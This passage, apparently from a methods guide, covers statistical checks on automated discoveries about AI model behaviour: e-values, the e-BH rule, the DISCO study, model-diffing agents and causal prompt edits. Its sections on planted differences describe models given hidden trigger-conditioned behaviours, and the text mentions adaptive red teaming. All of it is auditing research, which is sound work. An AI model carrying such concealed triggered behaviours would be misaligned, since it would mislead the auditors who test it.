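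Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule called e-BH. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least

K / (α × k)

and accepts the k hypotheses with the largest e-values. For 20 hypotheses and a 10% target, this threshold is 200/k. A single discovery needs an e-value of 200, two need 100 each, and all 20 would pass with 10 each.

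An e-value of 200 is hard to reach. With κ = 0.5, it requires a p-value of about 0.000006, whereas a lone discovery under Benjamini–Hochberg requires 0.005. A smaller κ gives larger e-values for very small p-values and smaller e-values for large ones. With κ = 0.2, a p-value of about 0.0002 is enough, and no other κ would allow a much larger p-value.

The table compares the rules for 20 hypotheses. The third column is calculated assuming 100 responses per group and rates near 50%. The last column shows the result of applying each rule to the 20 p-values above.

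| Rule | p-value needed for a lone discovery | Observed gap needed (points) | Discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 0.05 cut-off | 0.05 | 14 | 6 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% target | 0.005 | 20 | 5 |
| Bonferroni, 5% chance of any false positive | 0.0025 | 21 | 1 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 10% target | 0.0014 | 23 | 1 |
| e-BH, κ = 0.2, 10% target | 0.0002 | 27 | 0 |
| e-BH, κ = 0.5, 10% target | 0.000006 | 32 | 0 |

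The e-BH guarantee holds under any dependence between the hypotheses. Wang's proof is short. If the rule accepts R hypotheses, each of them has an e-value E of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/K. Each false discovery adds 1/R to the false share of the list, and therefore at most αE/K. The e-value of a false hypothesis averages at most 1, so each false hypothesis adds at most α/K on average. There are at most K false hypotheses, so the false share averages at most α. The proof needs no assumption about how the e-values are related, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the quantities are dependent.

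The same reasoning gives researchers some choice over which findings to report after seeing the results. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a review of the field, points out that a researcher may report any set of S hypotheses whose e-values all exceed K/(Sα). With 20 hypotheses (K = 20) and a 10% target (α = 0.1), the researcher could publish only the two most surprising findings if both had e-values above 100. This result does not hold for p-values.

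A researcher who tests a fixed list once and already has p-values gains little from converting them to e-values. Wang and Ramdas say that e-BH will then typically be no more powerful than Benjamini–Hochberg. The main advantage of e-BH appears when evidence arrives in stages.

### Testing in rounds

A researcher can multiply e-values from successive rounds of testing if each round uses new responses. If a hypothesis reaches p = 0.01 in every round and κ is 0.5, its e-value is 5 after one round, 25 after two, 125 after three and 625 after four, which is enough for a lone discovery among 20 hypotheses. If the researcher had planned exactly four rounds in advance, a single test on the pooled responses would have been more powerful, with a p-value of about 0.0000003. But with e-values, the guarantee still holds if the researcher looks at the results after each round and decides whether to continue,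 which the pooled test doesn't allow.

Multiplying two e-values from the same responses, such as those from two judges, does not give a valid e-value. Wang and Ramdas note that averaging them always gives a valid one.

POPPER, a system described in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), tests a single hypothesis in several ways and combines the results by multiplication. A language model derives consequences of the hypothesis, and a second agent tests each one on existing data. One hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The running product started at 1. The first test gave p = 1, which halved the product, and the second gave p = 0.0088, which raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth, with p = 0.00047, brought the product to 30.8. This passed the threshold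 of 10, which limits the chance of a false positive to 10%.

On three sets of shuffled data, where no hypothesis was true, POPPER wrongly accepted 8% to 10% of hypotheses. A version that combined the p-values with Fisher's method accepted 17% to 31%, because that method requires independent p-values and a stopping point chosen in advance. POPPER's guarantee applies to each hypothesis separately, so testing 60 false hypotheses could produce six false positives. The POPPER paper leaves control of the false discovery rate to future work.

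*Online* testing handles hypotheses that arrive one at a time with no fixed total. In the online form of e-BH, each hypothesis receives a share of the error allowance in advance, and the shares add up to at most 1. Equal shares for 20 hypotheses give ordinary e-BH. Shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on allow an unlimited number of hypotheses, but the tenth would need an e-value of more than 10,000 to be the only discovery at a 10% target. Madras and colleagues conclude that this flexibility is of little use when a query limit already caps the number of hypotheses.

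### The DISCO study

Madras and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested these methods directly on AI behaviour. Their hypotheses describe when a single model behaves in some way, not how two groups differ, but the problem of false discoveries is the same. They set five tasks:

- For which dishes does a model write a shorter recipe in English than in French?
- On which topics does it answer without hedging words such as "perhaps"?
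- When does an image model favour cats of a certain colour?
- When does it draw mostly right-handed people?
- When can it correctly complete the mirror image of a pattern?

Each search had between 400 and 900 queries. One confirmed discovery was that requests for gentle or docile cats produced more orange cats than requests for aggressive ones.

They first ran five methods that report hypotheses without any statistical test. The simplest, self-report, asks the model to describe its own behaviour. Two others spread queries over fixed categories. Adaptive red teaming chooses each batch of queries based on the previous one, and the "investigator agent" also keeps a log of all its observations. These methods had the estimated false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95 mentioned earlier.

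They then used e-BH as a wrapper. Each method used half its queries to propose hypotheses and half to test them, and they used e-BH with a 10% target to select which to keep. The average estimated rates fell to 2% or less on the text tasks, and to between 7% and 19% on the image tasks, sometimes above the target. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the hypotheses were too poorly specified to test properly. The wrapper also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average, partly because it left only half the queries for exploration.

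Another part of the loss comes from having to fix K beforehand. The proof of e-BH divides by K and treats it as a constant. If a search stops as soon as it has a lucky result, K is small exactly when an e-value is large, and the proof fails. A researcher can avoid this by setting K to the largest number of hypotheses the search could test. But if that number is 30 and the search tests only 10, a lone discovery needs an e-value of 300 instead of 100.

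DISCO is designed to use the number actually tested. In each round, a language model picks an earlier hypothesis or writes a new one, and the system sends a new batch of queries, calculates a p-value, converts it and multiplies it into that hypothesis's running e-value. When the queries run out, e-BH decides which hypotheses to accept. Four assumptions make this valid:

- DISCO stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a ceiling or it has had a set number of rounds. In the experiments these were 50 and three.
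- The component that picks hypotheses sees only a rough band for each e-value, so the results of one hypothesis influence the number tested only through its band.
- The distribution of p-values for false hypotheses is known. A small random adjustment makes it exactly uniform.
- The model's response depends only on the current prompt. A model that remembered earlier queries would violate this.

Under these assumptions, with two bands (below the ceiling and at or above it), the false discovery rate is at most

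α × A + M × H

where A is the average e-value of a false hypothesis that stays below the ceiling, H is the chance that a false hypothesis reaches it, and M is the maximum number of hypotheses. With κ = 0.5, a ceiling of 200, three rounds and at most 30 hypotheses, a 5% target gives 0.05 × 1.00 + 30 × 0.00006, or 5.2%. With κ = 0.2 and a ceiling of 50, the bound is 12%, so these settings matter.

The experiments used a version of the guarantee that DISCO calculates after the run. Under this version, there was on average at most about a 3% chance that any false hypothesis had reached the ceiling, and if none had, the expected share of false discoveries was at most 10%. In some runs, the component that picks hypotheses also received exact e-values and response details, which weakens the guarantee if a hypothesis ends just below the ceiling.

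The table gives average results per search. A discovery counts as true if it passed a replication test.

| Method | Estimated false discovery rate, text | True discoveries, text | Estimated false discovery rate, images | True discoveries, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 3.6 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 0.45 | 3.1 | 0.51 | 3.7 |
| Investigator agent | 0.27 | 4.0 | 0.53 | 3.5 |
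| Investigator agent with e-BH | 0.02 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| Testing in rounds, K fixed at the maximum | 0.01 | 4.4 | 0.00 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 0.00 | 7.1 | 0.01 | 6.9 |
| Testing in rounds, each e-value needs only 10 | 0.01 | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 |

DISCO found about 60% to 70% more true behaviours than the version with a fixed K. The rule in the last row did about as well as DISCO, though it accepts any hypothesis whose own e-value reaches 10, with no correction for the number tested. In a simulation where real patterns were rare, however, this rule exceeded the target false discovery rate and DISCO did not. The correction therefore matters most when the proposer is poor. DISCO's estimated false discovery rate was 1% or less, against a target of 10%, which suggests that it still rejects many true hypotheses.

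### How weak replication tests affect the estimates

Nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviours, so Madras and colleagues had to estimate the false discovery rates by replication. A fresh agent, built on the same models, tested each discovery on 100 new queries. The obvious estimate, the share of discoveries with a replication p-value above 0.05, counts a real difference as false whenever the test fails to detect it.

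The error can be large. Suppose the hypothesis is that a behaviour occurs in more than 10% of responses, and the true rate is 15%. A one-sided test on 100 responses will fail to detect this 57% of the time. Even if every discovery were true and like this one, the estimated false discovery rate would be 57%.

For this reason, Madras and colleagues mainly rely on the Storey estimator. It uses the fact that half of all false hypotheses should have replication p-values above 0.5, whereas true ones rarely do:

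estimated false share = 2 × (number of p-values above 0.5) / (number of discoveries)

with a maximum of 1. If 4 of 20 discoveries have p-values above 0.5, the estimate is 8 false ones, or 40%. In the example with a true rate of 15%, the estimate would average about 14% instead of 57%. This is much closer to the correct answer of zero, though still too high.

The estimator can also overstate the number of false hypotheses. One hypothesis from self-report was that an image model completed certain patterns correctly less than 90% of the time, but the model succeeded on 99 of 100 new ones, giving a p-value of 1.00. When many hypotheses are this wrong, far more than half of the false ones have p-values above 0.5, so doubling the number above 0.5 gives too high a total. For self-report on the hedging task, the Storey estimate was 1.00, while the simple threshold gave 0.81.

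The two estimates mostly agreed on average. For the five untested methods, the threshold gave 0.38 to 0.84 on text tasks and 0.49 to 0.62 on image tasks. The Storey estimator gave 0.27 to 0.93 on text tasks and 0.51 to 0.67 on image tasks. The exact figures are uncertain, but weak replication tests alone are unlikely to explain rates this high. Madras and colleagues add that a hypothesis may hold only for the kind of prompts their system generates, and replicating it with the same system would not reveal this limit.

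### More hypotheses or more responses

When the budget is fixed, each additional hypothesis leaves less data for the others. Suppose a researcher can afford 12,000 judge labels, one hypothesis in five is true, and each true hypothesis describes a 10-point gap with rates near 50%. The table shows what a Bonferroni correction at 0.05 would allow.

| Hypotheses | Responses per group for each | Chance that a true hypothesis passes | True hypotheses expected to pass |
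|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 3% | 0.3 |
| 20 | 300 | 28% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 600 | 74% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 99% | 1.0 |

Testing all 60 hypotheses on 100 responses per group is the worst choice, even though 12 of them are true. With the Benjamini–Hochberg rule and a 10% target, the researcher would find at least as many in every row, but 100 responses per group would still be too few. If the discovery set gives any indication of which hypotheses are true, the researcher can put those first, which makes a short list look even better.

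The conclusion changes when the hypotheses can share responses and labeling takes almost no effort, as when a program counts tables or question marks. The required sample size then grows slowly with the number of hypotheses. To detect a 10-point gap with 80% power under a Bonferroni correction, a test needs about 390 responses per group for one hypothesis, 740 for 20, 870 for 60 and 1,190 for 1,000. A researcher who already has 1,000 responses per group loses little by testing 60 hypotheses instead of 20.

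Hypotheses that need their own prompts have to share a limited number of queries. In the recipe task, the e-BH wrapper had 450 queries for testing, so a proposer that submitted eight hypotheses left about 56 for each. DISCO divides its queries less evenly. It tests a recipe hypothesis on 30 queries and abandons it if its e-value falls below 0.99. With κ = 0.5, this would remove about three-quarters of false hypotheses after one batch and leave more queries for the rest, but it could also drop a true hypothesis that had an unlucky start.

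## Checks to run on a significant difference

A small p-value, even after correction for the number of hypotheses, rules out little besides chance. A fault in the procedure can make every p-value too small, and a real difference can have a cause other than the one the hypothesis states. Five checks help find these problems: comparing a model with itself, planting a known difference, trying other prompts, looking for confounding, and changing the supposed trigger.

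### Comparing a model with itself

A researcher can run the whole procedure on two sets of responses from the same model, so that any difference it reports is false. The proposer writes its usual number of hypotheses, and the judge labels new responses. About 5% of the hypotheses should have p ≤ 0.05 before correction. With the Benjamini–Hochberg rule and a 5% target, about one run in 20 should validate at least one hypothesis. If these rates are much higher, the proposer's input may have included validation responses, or the judge's input may reveal which group each response came from.

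Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* tests how often an agent reports a difference between identical models. The agent both proposes and tests differences. It writes its own prompts, receives up to five responses to each prompt from each of two models, and must reach a conclusion within ten turns. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical, to distrust small samples, and to report no difference if its hypotheses fail. The DeepMind team ran the agent from 50 starting points and describes its false-positive rate on identical models as generally low.

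Five responses per model can establish only very large differences. If one model shows a behaviour in all five and the other in none, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.008, but three against none gives p = 0.17. If a behaviour occurs in half of a model's responses, two sets of five responses from that model will differ by three or more about one time in nine. An agent that compares tone, length, formatting and content over ten turns will see many gaps of this size.

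Some of the differences the agent found are large enough that this objection doesn't undermine them. For example, it reported that in short stories about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero male and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the hero's sex and name. A few dozen new stories from each model would be enough to show whether this is true.

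The agent also chooses each prompt after reading the previous responses, so it has no held-out data. The DeepMind team expects separate agents for proposing and validating hypotheses would substantially reduce false positives, much as a separate reviewer helps with code. The validating agent could also use new prompts and larger samples.

Passing this check is only modest reassurance. Even if 50 runs produce no false findings, the false-positive rate could be as high as about 6%. Because both sets of responses come from the same model, they are alike in length and style, so the check can't reveal whether the judge would misread one model's responses more often than another's. It also can't reveal whether the test wrongly treats repeated answers to shared prompts as independent. That error matters when the gap between two models varies from prompt to prompt, and there is no such gap when a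 model is compared with itself.

### Planting a known difference

The opposite check is to create a difference and see whether the procedure finds it. Pope and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the same model instructed to answer as a person with a given trait, such as an interest in art or a belief in Buddhism. They tested 36 of these personas one at a time and ran their method four times on each. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a particular statement from Anthropic's Persona dataset, which contains statements about personality, values and goals. For each persona, they excluded the prompts about that trait and counted results on the other 35 topics.

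The judge blindly scored 80 held-out responses for each topic's hypothesis, 40 from each version of the model. An average of 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed a Mann–Whitney test after Benjamini–Hochberg correction at a 5% false discovery rate, and their mean AUC was 0.94.

Another language model classified whether each validated hypothesis described the planted persona. In every run, it matched at least one hypothesis to the persona, which Pope and colleagues count as recovery. This standard is lenient because each run has about 35 validated hypotheses and only one has to match. If the model had a 5% chance of wrongly matching each hypothesis, 83% of runs would count as recoveries even if no hypothesis described the persona.

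The share of topics where the persona was recovered is more informative. It averaged 65%, far too high for occasional matching errors to explain. But for opposition to LGBTQ rights it was only 10%, probably because the model was reluctant to express that view. A recovery rate of 10% is weak evidence, because in a sample of 60 hypotheses the matching model disagreed with one human rater on 17% and with another on 23%.

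The hypotheses that did not match the planted persona still had an average AUC of 0.90. Most described a related but vaguer trait. A hypothesis can therefore pass validation easily without describing the specific difference that made it pass.

These personas changed nearly every response, so they are much easier to find than a 10-point gap. A researcher who cares about gaps of that size can create one by choosing a behaviour the model never shows and instructing the model to show it on a random tenth of the prompts. Repeating this with 20 behaviours gives a rough estimate of how many such differences the procedure misses.

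The DeepMind team planted differences that depended on the prompt. For instance, their modified model would avoid the letter "e" whenever a prompt mentioned an animal. They added the instruction to behave this way only when another language model confirmed that the prompt met the condition. A permanent instruction might have changed other responses too, and the agent would have lost marks for reporting those differences even though they were real. The agent earned half the marks for identifying the behaviour and half for identifying the condition, with partial credit for a narrower version of either.

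The agent was generally better at finding a changed behaviour than at finding the condition that triggered it. In one test, the modified model changed its usual indentation in Python code only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent reported that one model used four spaces and the other two, but it didn't report the trigger. Someone who tested that claim on programming prompts that don't mention animals would find no difference.

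### Differences nobody proposed

The DeepMind agent also failed to find the planted trait in the Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. Kempf and colleagues' two methods had missed the trait on a fixed set of prompts that seldom revealed it, but the agent could write any prompt, including a question about what to wear to a wedding. It reported instead that the trained model gave shorter answers, used less formatting and less often identified itself as an AI when discussing safety. The differences that the team spot-checked seemed real.

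The DeepMind team attributes the result to the trained model rather than the agent, because the training had side effects that were easier to notice than the intended trait. That explanation is fair, but an auditor could face the same problem. Training can change a real model in many ways at once, and the most important change may not be the most noticeable.

Validation cannot find differences that the proposer missed, because it tests only the hypotheses the proposer wrote. A false discovery rate of 5% limits the errors among reported differences but does not measure how many differences the proposer overlooked. Planting known differences can help estimate this, but only for differences similar to the planted ones.

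Even if a proposer had suggested this trait, the judge might not have confirmed it. Kempf and colleagues found two travel articles that advised modest dress "especially for women", but their judge decided that one assumed a female reader and the other described local culture.

### Trying other prompts and another judge

Pope and colleagues applied their method to three real modifications. Distillation trained a Llama model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge editing changed ten facts directly in another Llama model's weights. Unlearning was meant to make a third Llama model forget the Harry Potter books.

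They used three sets of prompts for each. The Persona prompts were the same as before. BOLD contains the openings of Wikipedia sentences for a model to complete, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column shows the results of applying each validated hypothesis to other topics within the same set of prompts.

| Modification | Prompts | Hypotheses | Validated | AUC, same topic | AUC, other topics |
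|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Distillation | BOLD | 50 | 25 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Distillation | TruthfulQA | 15 | 13 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Knowledge editing | BOLD | 50 | 37 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Knowledge editing | TruthfulQA | 15 | 13 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | – | – |
| Unlearning | BOLD | 50 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
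| Unlearning | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Sample size does not explain why the number of validated hypotheses on the Persona prompts fell from 108 to 41 to 0. The judge scored 120 responses per hypothesis for distillation, 200 for knowledge editing and 400 for unlearning, so unlearning had the most sensitive test but no validated hypotheses. Pope and colleagues calculate that if only one of 135 hypotheses is significant, its AUC must be at least about 0.72 with 80 judgments, 0.68 with 120, 0.64 with 200 and 0.60 with 400.

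These figures are conservative because the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off loosens as more hypotheses pass. When 108 of 135 pass, the cut-off is 0.04, and an AUC of 0.59 is enough to pass with 120 judgments. The weakest validated hypothesis for distillation on these prompts had an AUC of 0.59.

The unlearning results show why the choice of prompts matters. The average AUC of all 135 Persona hypotheses was 0.50, so as a group they predicted no better than chance. A company that tested only the Persona prompts might have concluded that unlearning had no side effects. On BOLD, the ten validated hypotheses, none of which mentioned Harry Potter, described a model that more often left sentences unfinished, gave generic answers or got facts wrong.

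The BOLD finding depends heavily on the judge. Pope and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other language models as judges. Across all three sets of prompts, about ten unlearning hypotheses passed validation with the original judge, one with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and two with GPT-5-nano. For distillation, the totals were similar, at 158, 160 and 134. The unlearning hypotheses only just passed with the original judge, so a slightly less sensitive one could miss them even if the effects are real. But a result that nearly disappears with a new judge needs human labels before anyone acts on it.

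A difference can also be strong on one topic and almost absent elsewhere. One of the ten edited facts changed the city where the theatre director Abel Seyler lived when he died to Tirana, the capital of Albania. On BOLD prompts about entertainers, the edited model often described them as political figures with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. The hypothesis describing this had an AUC of 0.88 on that topic and 0.56 on others. The side effect is real and rather alarming, but the evidence supports it mainly for sentences about entertainers.

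A hypothesis that holds across topics may not hold for other kinds of prompt. BOLD's prompts are unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, so a hypothesis that holds across all 50 topics has been tested only on that kind of prompt. If the claim is about ordinary users, the researcher should also test it on the kinds of requests they make.

### Repeated answers and bundled claims

The Mann–Whitney test assumes independent scores, but the TruthfulQA scores were not independent. Pope and colleagues took one response per Persona prompt from each model, but TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so they collected 20 to 100 responses to each question.

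Fifteen topics have about 54 questions each. If half are for validation, the 100 knowledge-editing scores per model come from about 27 questions, or nearly four scores per question. By a rough calculation, with an intraclass correlation of 0.4 as in the earlier examples, the standard error would be about 1.4 times as large as the one used in the test. The p-value for the weakest validated hypothesis (AUC about 0.60) would rise from 0.01 to 0.054, and the hypothesis would narrowly fail. For a typical hypothesis (AUC 0.71), the p-value would rise only to about 0.0003.

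Both models answered the same questions, which should reduce the error somewhat, so the true loss is probably smaller. Resampling whole questions would measure that loss. The counts for the Persona prompts don't have this problem.

A more general weakness is that a hypothesis combining several claims can pass when only one of them is accurate. For example, a hypothesis might state that group A's responses are longer, more formal and more cautious than group B's, when the groups differ only in length. Say 90% of group A's responses are long, compared with 30% of group B's, while half of each group's responses are formal and half are cautious. If the judge scores each response by the number of claims it fits, and the three properties are unrelated, the AUC will be about 0.69.

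Length alone would have given an AUC of 0.80. The two false clauses lower it to 0.69, which is still enough to pass with 120 judgments, even as the only discovery among 135. The p-value is correct for the description as a whole, but a reader told that the hypothesis "passed validation" will probably believe all three clauses.

Pope and colleagues also wrote shorter versions of some validated hypotheses, which did not always perform as well. For prompts about narcissism, the full description of the distilled model had an AUC of 0.90, while the short version had an AUC of 0.75. The short version evidently left out details that had helped the judge tell the models apart. For prompts about LGBTQ rights, the short version did slightly better.

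The same caution applies to the themes, such as "reduced factuality", that Pope and colleagues' software extracts from its validated hypotheses. The themes are easier to read than the hypotheses, but the software does not test them, and Pope and colleagues suggest testing them as future work. Before publishing a theme, a researcher should turn it into a property and test it on new responses.

### Looking for confounding

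A *confounder* is a third factor that produces an association between two others. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from speeches in the United States Congress. HypotheSAEs, the system by Movva and colleagues, identified the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" as a predictor of a Republican speaker (p < 0.001). But the phrase is used mainly by the majority party, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. When Sengupta and colleagues' software accounted for the session, the phrase lost its predictive power, and in sessions with a Democratic majority it predicted a Democrat.

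The remedy is to compare the groups within *strata*, subsets where the third factor is the same. Suppose the majority party uses the phrase in 10% of its speeches, the minority party uses it in 4%, and each party gives 5,000 speeches.

| Sessions | Republican speeches with the phrase | Democratic speeches with the phrase | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican majority | 475 of 4,750 (10%) | 190 of 4,750 (4%) | +6 |
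| Democratic majority | 10 of 250 (4%) | 25 of 250 (10%) | −6 |
| All | 485 of 5,000 (9.7%) | 215 of 5,000 (4.3%) | +5.4 |

The overall gap is misleading even though it is more than ten standard errors from zero. If the researcher splits the speeches at random, the gap will reappear in the held-out validation set, because about 95% of those speeches will also come from Republican-majority sessions. The reversal appears only in the comparison within each kind of session. Even an average of the two gaps would hide it if larger strata counted for more, so the researcher should look at every stratum separately.

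Sengupta and colleagues' system automates this search. One language model proposes a hypothesis, and a second tests it and reports the size of the effect. The first then suggests possible confounders or conditions for another test. Data scientists who reviewed the results rejected fewer than 5% of the hypotheses the system had accepted, compared with 20% to 25% for earlier methods. But the system can adjust only for factors it can measure. It caught the error about Congress because the data included the session of each speech.

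Response length is an obvious factor to record when comparing AI models. In Kempf and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave responses that averaged 68 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the original averaged 496. Almost anything that takes space, such as examples, warnings or headings, will be more common in the original's responses.

The running example could have the same explanation. Suppose the 34 and 22 clarifying questions divide as follows:

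| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Long responses | 28 of 70 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Short responses | 6 of 30 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| All responses | 34 of 100 | 22 of 100 |

Among responses of similar length, the groups ask equally often. The whole 12-point gap arises because group A writes more long responses. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the strata into one figure:

adjusted gap = sum of (weight × gap) / sum of weights

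Each stratum's weight is n × m / (n + m), where n and m are the numbers of responses in it from the two groups, so strata with many responses from both groups count more. The weights here are 8.75 for long responses and 22.5 for short ones, and the adjusted gap is zero. The 95% confidence interval extends about 15 points either side of zero, so length could explain the gap, but the data don't establish that it does.

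Adjusting for length also changes the claim. The unadjusted figure shows that users of group A see more clarifying questions, whatever the reason, and that may be all a company choosing between the two groups cares about. The adjusted figure compares the groups at equal response length, which matters more to someone who wants to know whether training made a model more curious. Even then it can mislead, because a clarifying question may itself lengthen a response, or shorten it by replacing a long answer.

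Refusals cause a similar problem. Suppose group A asks a question in 34 of 100 responses and refuses no requests, while group B asks a question in 22 of 100 responses and refuses 35 requests. All 22 questions are in group B's 65 real answers, a rate of 34%, the same as group A's. But group A's 34% covers all 100 prompts, including those group B refused. A fairer comparison uses only the prompts that both groups answered, and the researcher should also report the difference in refusals.

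Giving both groups the same prompts stops the prompt mix from creating a gap where none exists, but the mix still affects the gap's size and even its direction, as in the Congress example. WildChat, for example, contains large families of nearly identical requests from automated programs. If one such family makes up a fifth of the prompts and only one model treats those requests as vague, the average gap can be sizeable even though human users would never notice it. Limiting the number of prompts from each family and checking the gap by topic would reveal this.

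Searching many strata can also produce false findings. Dividing 100 responses per group into four equal strata leaves 25 per group in each, so the standard error of the gap between two rates near 50% is about 14 percentage points. Among four such gaps, one will often be reversed by chance. The researcher should choose a few strata in advance and test any surprising reversal on new responses.

### Changing the supposed trigger

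When a hypothesis names a cause, the most direct check is to change that cause and leave the rest of the prompt alone. CHIVE, which Karvonen, Ong and colleagues introduced in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), automates such experiments for single models. Karvonen and colleagues developed it through a research programme at Anthropic. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
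2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it. The question stays the same from then on.
3. The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and compares how often the behaviour occurs. It runs about 10 to 15 such experiments, including some meant to rule out rival explanations.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

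In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. Despite the names, the function multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also misled the model, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

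Chance can't explain a drop from 26 to 1, and the edit changed only the names, so the names caused the error in this script. But all 60 responses concern that one script, and a general claim that Gemma relies too much on names would require testing many scripts.

Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as having an effect if it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and as having no effect if the change is at most 15, and they leave out results in between. With 30 responses per version and rates near 50%, the standard error of a change is about 13 points, so a 50-point change is convincing. A change of 15 points or less is less conclusive. An edit with a true effect of 30 points would fall in that range about one time in ten, so "no effect" means only that the effect is not very large.

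The measured baseline may be slightly too high. CHIVE takes it from the same 30 responses in which the investigator first noticed the behaviour, and the investigator may notice some behaviours because they happened to be common in that sample. Even an edit with no effect would then seem to reduce them. This bias is unlikely to reach 50 points, and about 90% of the results held up when another agent repeated the edits. A researcher looking for smaller effects should also collect new responses to the unedited prompt.

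Edits can introduce their own confounders. Making a vague request specific usually makes it longer, so either change could affect the model's behaviour. CHIVE uses a language model to flag edits that changed more than one thing, and this check removed about a tenth of the remaining claims. The researcher can also add a control edit, such as a sentence of the same length that leaves the request vague.

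Karvonen and colleagues then used the results to test whether predictions could replace the experiments. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour by at least 30 points. In some versions of the test, Claude also had one of three tools that read the internal activity of the model being studied. None of the tools improved the predictions. For Gemma, they changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all settings, and every confidence interval included zero. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive for now.

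Two Qwen models trained to predict how edits would change their own behaviour improved greatly, including on types of prompt absent from their training data. They came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations. In a separate test with two smaller models, a model trained on data about another model predicted the other model's behaviour as well as that model could itself. A model's explanation of its own behaviour therefore can't replace running the edit.

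To explain a difference between two groups, the researcher has to make the same edit for both. Suppose that on 100 vague requests, group A asks a clarifying question 60 times and group B 35 times. After the researcher adds the missing details, the counts fall to 15 and 12. Vagueness clearly prompts questions from both groups, but the relevant result is that the gap between them shrinks from 25 points to 3. If the four sets of responses are independent, the standard error of that 22-point change is

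√((0.60 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 100) ≈ 0.084

or 8.4 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.009. The change in a gap is harder to measure than the gap itself, because it combines the chance variation of four rates instead of two. If the gap had shrunk only from 25 points to 13, the same 100 prompts would not have been enough to show that vagueness had anything to do with the difference between the groups.
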